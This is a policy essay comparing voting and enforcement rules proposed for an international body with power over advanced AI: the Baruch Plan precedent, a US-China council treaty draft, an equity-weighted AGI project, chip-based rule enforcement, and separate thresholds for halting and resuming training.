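The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose members are national standards bodies, publishes standards for managing AI systems. A draft normally passes if two-thirds of the participating members that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Companies can ignore the standards, but WTO rules generally require governments to base their technical regulations on any relevant international standards. A country whose standards body is outvoted on an AI standard may therefore have to justify departing from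 it in its own law.

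## Which decision rules have been proposed for a body with power over advanced AI, and would they work?

No international body that now deals with AI can order a government to stop training an AI system. Researchers have drafted rules for bodies that could. The closest precedent is a 1946 United States proposal for an international authority with similar power over atomic energy. Talks on the proposal failed, and the public disagreement was mainly about the veto.

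### The Baruch Plan

Bernard Baruch, an adviser to American presidents since the First World War, presented the plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. His speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), proposed an international authority that would own or manage every atomic activity that could threaten world security, and would license and inspect the rest. Once this system worked, the United States would stop making atomic bombs and dispose of those it had.

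Baruch took most of this from an earlier American report. According to the US Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, that report left out enforcement so as not to suggest mistrust of the Soviet Union. Baruch added fixed penalties. Any permanent member could have blocked them under the UN Charter, so he insisted on "no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". He was worried about time, because a country that seized one of the authority's plants might build a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

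An American memorandum that July argued that controls would be useless if a signatory could veto the treaty's enforcement. It is quoted in a newspaper report on Papers Past, a New Zealand archive.

The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, wanted a ban on nuclear weapons first and measures to enforce it afterwards. He rejected any limit on the veto over sanctions. By December 1946, however, he accepted that inspectors could make day-to-day decisions by majority vote, according to a newspaper report by Kihss (1946). In a speech the following March, he explained his wider fear that a majority in the control body might make one-sided decisions and that the Soviet Union could not count on its goodwill (Papers Past, *Russia Wants Atomic Bombs All Destroyed*).

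The voting gave some support to this argument about domination. On 30 December 1946 the Commission adopted the American principles by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the Commission could only report to the Security Council. On 22 June 1948 nine of the eleven Council members supported a resolution on the Commission's reports, but the Soviet Union vetoed it, according to the US State Department. The Council only forwarded the reports to the General Assembly. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949.

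Keeping the veto would probably not have saved the plan. The Department of Energy reports that a Soviet diplomat privately told one of Baruch's aides that his country wanted to pursue its own policies without outside control. Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement possible or desirable, according to the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*. The United States would not give up its bombs until the controls were working.

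*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. It describes one study's conclusion that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. According to that study, rivals will not see an AI agreement as fair if it locks in one country's lead.

### A council of two governments

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty to stop anyone from building AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that regards such AI as a threat to human survival.

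The draft limits the computation used to train a model, because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained. It measures computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps a computer performs. Training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal, those between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval, and smaller ones would not. Owners would also have to keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 in total in 2025) in a monitored facility.

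Article III of the draft sets out who decides:

1. An Executive Council, initially the United States and China, sets policy and the budget. It appoints the director-general of a technical body and can dismiss that person.
2. The Council needs consensus for any new measure, so either government can block one.
3. The technical body proposes changes to definitions and safeguards, and either government can veto its decisions.
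4. If waiting would be dangerous, the director-general can immediately change the computing limits, the size of chip cluster that needs monitoring or the boundaries of banned research.
5. An emergency change lasts thirty days. It then ends unless the Council approves it, which again takes both governments.

It is unclear whether a government can veto an emergency change during the thirty days. The commentary on the article suggests so, describing the technical body's rapid decisions as subject to a veto by any Council member. If so, the director-general could not guarantee even one day of restraint. But the fourth and fifth steps make more sense if the change stands for the full thirty days.

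Other countries could join the treaty but would have no vote. They could suggest amendments, but the Council could ignore these, and any amendments it adopted would bind them too. This gives the United States and China more power than the permanent members have in the Security Council, where all five together still need the votes of four elected members. Scher and colleagues defend the arrangement by arguing that these two countries lead in AI and that a small group can change the rules quickly. The Council could admit more members, each with a veto of its own.

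Each government can also veto individual training runs. An American and a Chinese inspector at the site must both give written approval before any run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP can begin.

### Votes in proportion to investment

The members of a coalition could instead build advanced AI together and agree not to build it separately. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the philosopher William MacAskill, sets out such a plan. He defines AGI (artificial general intelligence) as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can.

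The nine founders would be Australia, Canada, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They would ban training the most advanced models outside the project. MacAskill does not include China as a founder because he assumes that the United States would refuse, but China could buy a share later.

The United States would hold 52% of the equity and the other founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries that follow the project's rules, whether or not they join. The remaining 23% would be for sale to other countries and companies, but companies would get no votes.

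Votes are allocated by equity, and most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could usually decide alone. Major decisions, such as what goals to give the AI or when to deploy it, need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. How far the requirement for two-thirds of the votes restrains the United States depends on how much of the equity carries votes.

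| Equity with voting rights | Points needed for two-thirds | Points the United States needs from others |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 points | 66.7 | 14.7 |
| 77 points, if companies buy all the shares for sale | 51.3 | None |
| 67 points, if only the founders vote | 44.7 | None |

If the equity with voting rights totals 78 points or less, the United States meets the two-thirds requirement alone. Whatever the total, it can also block a major decision alone, because the others together hold only 48 points.

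The effective check on the United States is therefore the requirement that two-thirds of the nine founders agree. The United States needs the support of five other founders, and any four founders can block a decision. However, the draft treaty in the plan's appendix omits this condition and requires only two-thirds of the votes. Under that text, if companies bought all the shares for sale, the United States could make every major decision alone.

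The plan is modelled on Intelsat, which the United States and its allies founded in 1964 to run communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes Intelsat's simpler check. The United States began with 60.1% of the votes, but important decisions needed 12.5 percentage points more than the American share, which required some European support. This check worked however large the American share was.

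For some of these decisions, including those on budgets and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 points if members had not agreed after 60 days. Australia, Canada and Japan together held exactly 8.5%, so European members could delay such a decision but not block it forever. In practice, Intelsat's members took most decisions unanimously.

MacAskill also proposes physical safeguards in case the United States ignores the votes and seizes the project. Half of the computing power would be outside the United States, and the leaders of all nine founders would have access to switches that shut down the data centres. If technically feasible, the project would encrypt its models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and give each founder a part. At least six of the nine founders would have to cooperate to decrypt them.

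### Rules built into the chips

Voting rules normally depend on governments to carry out the result. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) examines a technology that could partly remove this dependence. Manufacturers would add a secure processor to each AI chip to block any computation that broke the agreed rules. The processor would accept new rules only if they carried the right digital signatures.

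In the basic proposal, a small group of governments act as named approvers, and all of them must sign a change, so each has a veto. The alternative is a "k-of-n" rule, under which a change needs *k* of the *n* votes. If nine of twelve votes are enough, it takes four to block a change.

Aarne and Petrie worry that under a k-of-n rule, the other members could collude against a major state that cannot block changes alone. Those members could sign rules that slow down a type of chip or AI model used mainly by that state, perhaps to make it share its technology. Aarne and Petrie see no clear way to guarantee that rules are neutral, so a hostile rule could be passed off as a safety measure. They expect major states to insist on enough votes to block changes, which would in effect make them approvers.

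This is close to Gromyko's objection and has the same drawback. If every approver must agree to a new restriction, the approver least worried about AI decides how safe everyone has to be. A k-of-n rule could restrain a state gathering dangerous power. Governments might accept such a rule if they were unsure whom it would be used against, the kind of uncertainty Buchanan and Tullock assumed.

Rules would also expire, for example after three months, and a chip with expired rules would shut down, so users would have to install the latest version. If renewal needed every approver's signature, one approver could threaten to switch off the world's AI chips, so in the basic version of the proposal a majority of approvers can extend the current rules.

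The number of signatures needed for an extension also matters. If one is enough, a government could publicly approve stricter rules while secretly extending the old ones for its own data centres. If two of three approvers must sign, any two can refuse and make demands of the third.

### Four cases

The table shows who would have to agree in four situations, assuming that emergency changes under the first design stand for thirty days.

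| Case | Executive Council | Votes by investment | Named approvers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halting dangerous training at once | The technical body | The United States, or possibly any founder with a switch | Every approver |
| Restarting | Nobody, if the halt depends on an emergency limit that has expired | The United States, unless another founder uses a switch | Every approver, if it means looser rules |
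| Punishing a member with a veto | The accused must consent, but other states may act alone | The accused must consent | No vote needed, as long as the chips are secure |
| Tightening an outdated limit | Both governments | The United States | Every approver |

If a model began to show a dangerous ability during training, the technical body in the first design could pause that run, or a whole class of runs, without waiting for the Council. MacAskill's plan does not list a pause among its major decisions, so the United States could order one with its own votes. The plan does not specify whether one founder could use the shutdown switches alone. If one could, any of the nine founding governments could stop the project on its own.

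Chip rules are poorly suited to emergencies. Even if every approver signed a stricter rule within hours, chips with the old version could keep running until that version expired, perhaps three months later. The approvers would do better to agree in advance on what the chips should refuse.

Under the first design, an emergency limit ends after thirty days unless both governments extend it, even if the danger remains. A government that wants to restart training can therefore refuse the extension and wait. For example, the director-general might lower the approval threshold for training runs from 10²² to 10²¹ FLOP. If either government refused to extend the change, runs between those two levels would no longer need approval from day 31. Larger runs are better controlled, because each new one still needs approval from both inspectors.

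MacAskill's plan has no separate rule for restarting data centres, so the United States could vote to restart them as soon as an ally had shut them down, and the ally could then shut them down again. With named approvers, any one of them could keep strict rules in force for as long as it liked.

Baruch's main concern was a violation by a member with a veto, and the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues still gives members a veto. The Council must agree by consensus before anyone can inspect a suspected site, so the United States could block an inspection of an American data centre or an ally's. It could also stop the Council from finding that a violation had taken place.

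Taking away the accused government's vote, as the OSCE's consensus-minus-one rule does, would not work on a council with two members, because the accuser would become the only judge. A larger council would solve that problem, but two accused members could then shield each other, as Hungary and Poland did in the EU.

The draft relies instead on action outside the Council. Under Article XII, any member state with credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence may take "necessary and proportionate" action to stop it, including cyberattacks and, as a last resort, military strikes on AI hardware. The Council reviews the action afterwards, but since it decides by consensus, the United States or China could presumably block any criticism of its own attack.

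The report that the UN Atomic Energy Commission adopted in 1946 included a similar exception. As Kihss reported, a grave violation might justify self-defence under the UN Charter. Such an exception keeps a veto from protecting a violator completely, but between nuclear powers, enforcement would then depend on the threat of war instead of a vote.

Under MacAskill's plan, enforcement is a major decision, so the United States can block action against itself, and any four founders can protect one of their number. But the split model weights are a safeguard that doesn't depend on a finding of guilt. If the United States seized the data centres, it would still need five other founders to decrypt the models.

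Secure chips also enforce their rules without a vote. Aarne and Petrie describe how one approving government could secretly find a way around the rules, then veto any loosening of them on the others' chips, so that it alone remained free of them. Under a k-of-n rule, the others could respond without its signature.

A fixed limit on computation becomes outdated because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less of it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimates that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If that is right, after two years the same limit would allow a model that would have taken about 36 times as much computation to train at the start.

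With a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, the largest legal run after two years would therefore match a run of about 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the original efficiency. After about two years and seven months, a run of 10²² FLOP, which needs no approval, would match the largest legal run at the original efficiency.

The limits on chips would also weaken. The drafters estimate that 16 H100s need about a week for 10²² FLOP, so a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take almost two years. Two years later, the same chips could produce an equally capable model in about three weeks. That run would still need approval, but the owner could hide it more easily because a cluster of that size does not have to be in a monitored facility.

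Scher and colleagues use an older estimate of threefold progress a year. At that rate, a limit left unchanged for two years would permit nine times as much as it did at the start. They also want to ban the research that produces these gains. If the ban worked, the amount permitted would grow more slowly.

A veto normally preserves the status quo, but if a government vetoes a lower limit, the number in the treaty stays the same while the models allowed under that limit become more capable every year. Either the United States or China could block a lower limit under the first design, and any approver could under the third. The director-general could lower the limit for thirty days, but the draft does not specify whether the director-general could repeat the order every month.

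Under MacAskill's plan, members may not exceed 10²⁷ FLOP outside the project without permission. The project can adjust this limit, apparently by simple majority, so the United States could raise or lower it without anyone else's support.

The negotiators could reverse the default, as the Iran snapback did. For example, the limit could fall to a sixth of its level every year unless the members agreed on another figure. It would drop from 10²⁴ to about 2.8 × 10²² FLOP after two years, and a veto would then protect the lower limit. If efficiency had improved only threefold a year, the largest legal run would have a quarter of the effective compute it had at the start. Members would need consensus to correct this, so the rule would favour caution whenever the forecast was wrong.

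### Separate thresholds for stopping and proceeding

A wrongly ordered pause wastes time and money, but members can usually reverse it. Once a developer has published a model's weights, nobody can recall the copies. This difference is a reason to let a few members order a pause, but to require much wider agreement, or even give every member a veto, for steps that nobody can undo.

The votes needed to halt the work and the votes needed to restart it must add up to more than the total number of members. If three of nine members can order a halt, for example, a restart must require at least seven votes, because if six were enough, the other six members could reverse the halt immediately. By the same rule, if one member can halt the work, everyone must agree to restart it, which gives each member a veto over the whole project.

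A very low threshold also produces many false alarms. Suppose each of the nine members judges the evidence independently, with a 70% chance of wanting a halt when there is a real danger and a 10% chance when there is none.

| Members needed for a halt | Chance of a halt when the danger is real | Chance of a halt when there is no danger |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | More than 99.9% | 61% |
| 2 | More than 99.9% | 23% |
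| 3 | 99.6% | 5% |
| 5 | 90% | 0.1% |
| 9 | 4% | Almost 0% |

Requiring three of the nine members to agree to a halt, instead of one, hardly reduces the chance of stopping a real danger and prevents most false alarms. Requiring all nine makes the power to halt almost useless. But governments would share test results, and if all nine relied on the same faulty test, the threshold would make little difference.

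A time limit can keep a small minority from stopping work forever. For example, three of the nine members could order a halt for thirty days, five could extend it, and any member could veto publishing the weights. If only three or four members were still worried after thirty days, training would resume, since others could reverse that step later, but the worried members could still block publication.

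The same division could apply to computing limits. Three members could lower a limit for thirty days and five could make the lower limit permanent, but raising it would need everyone's agreement. A member accused of breaking the rules could not veto a halt at its own data centres, and the others could order one without first proving its guilt. They would still need a way to enforce the halt, such as shutdown switches or secure chips.

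Each of the three designs has some of these features, but none has all of them. The first lets a technical body act before the governments vote. MacAskill's plan requires six founders to decrypt the weights and may let a single founder shut down the data centres. Aarne and Petrie consider accepting the approvers' power to stop everything, but only for chips used in AI research. Chips that run finished models for the public would follow more permanent rules, so a dispute between governments would not cut off services people rely on.

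### Misuse of the power to stop

A government that is behind in AI gains time if it can halt the leader. It could also threaten repeated halts to win concessions on other issues, as Hungary did with aid to Ukraine. In the worst case, a group of states could disable an opponent's AI systems just before attacking it.

Rules could limit this abuse by requiring members to publish their evidence or wait several months before ordering another halt. The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted has a similar limit of 20 surprise inspections per country each year. But any such limit could also delay a necessary halt.

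The case for a low threshold applies only if the halt is reversible. Scher and colleagues mention switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut off each other's chips, although their draft does not require these switches. A decision to destroy hardware worth billions of dollars needs as much agreement as a decision to publish a model. MacAskill's plan does not specify whether its switches would do lasting damage.

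### Disputes over what cannot be undone

Publishing weights is clearly irreversible, but other cases are harder to classify. Decrypting a model is reversible only until someone copies it. A developer who starts a training run can delete the resulting model, but nobody knows in advance when a model will become dangerous, and someone might steal it before the developer deletes it.

Delay can also have permanent effects. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. An American government could therefore argue that it would lose its lead during a long halt and might never regain it, so a decision to halt should require as much agreement as a decision to publish.

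If each member can veto the preliminary decision about which voting threshold applies, it can make any question require its consent, as the Soviet Union did with the double veto in the Security Council. Members could instead agree on a list of irreversible steps when they set up the body, and let an independent official classify new cases unless a majority disagreed. The list would need frequent updates because developers keep inventing new methods.

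### Members that leave

The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues requires a withdrawing state to give twelve months' notice and, during that time, to hand over or disable all its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. A great power that left to build advanced AI would have little reason to comply. The drafters acknowledge this problem and point to North Korea, which left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons programme despite sanctions.

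Secure chips would make a sudden departure harder, since no state could rewrite the rules on its existing chips by itself. But a country with its own chip industry could gradually replace those chips with ones without those rules. Under MacAskill's plan, the other founders could threaten to stop supplying the United States with chipmaking machines. That threat would weaken once the United States had enough chips.

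Aarne and Petrie calculate when two rival blocs would stay in an agreement. In one of their examples, winning the AI race is worth 1.5 times as much as the present balance of power, and the first to leave has at most a 75% chance of winning. They find that under those assumptions, even a 10% risk of catastrophe in an uncontrolled race could be enough to keep both sides in the agreement.

In a simplified example, the present balance has a value of 1 and losing the race has a value of 0. With no risk of catastrophe, leaving is worth 75% of 1.5, or about 1.13. If a catastrophe is also valued at 0, a 10% risk of one reduces this to about 1.01, still slightly more than the value of staying. The risk therefore keeps a government in the agreement only if the government considers a catastrophe worse than losing the race.

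A veto would give powerful states another reason to join and stay, as it did when the UN was founded. But if the United States and China could each veto even a short halt, the body could not restrain either of them in an emergency. Under separate thresholds, neither could block a short halt, but each would have a veto over permanent steps. They would be more likely to accept this if both feared a catastrophe, but Scher and colleagues judged in 2025 that neither government was worried enough to stop developing more advanced AI.
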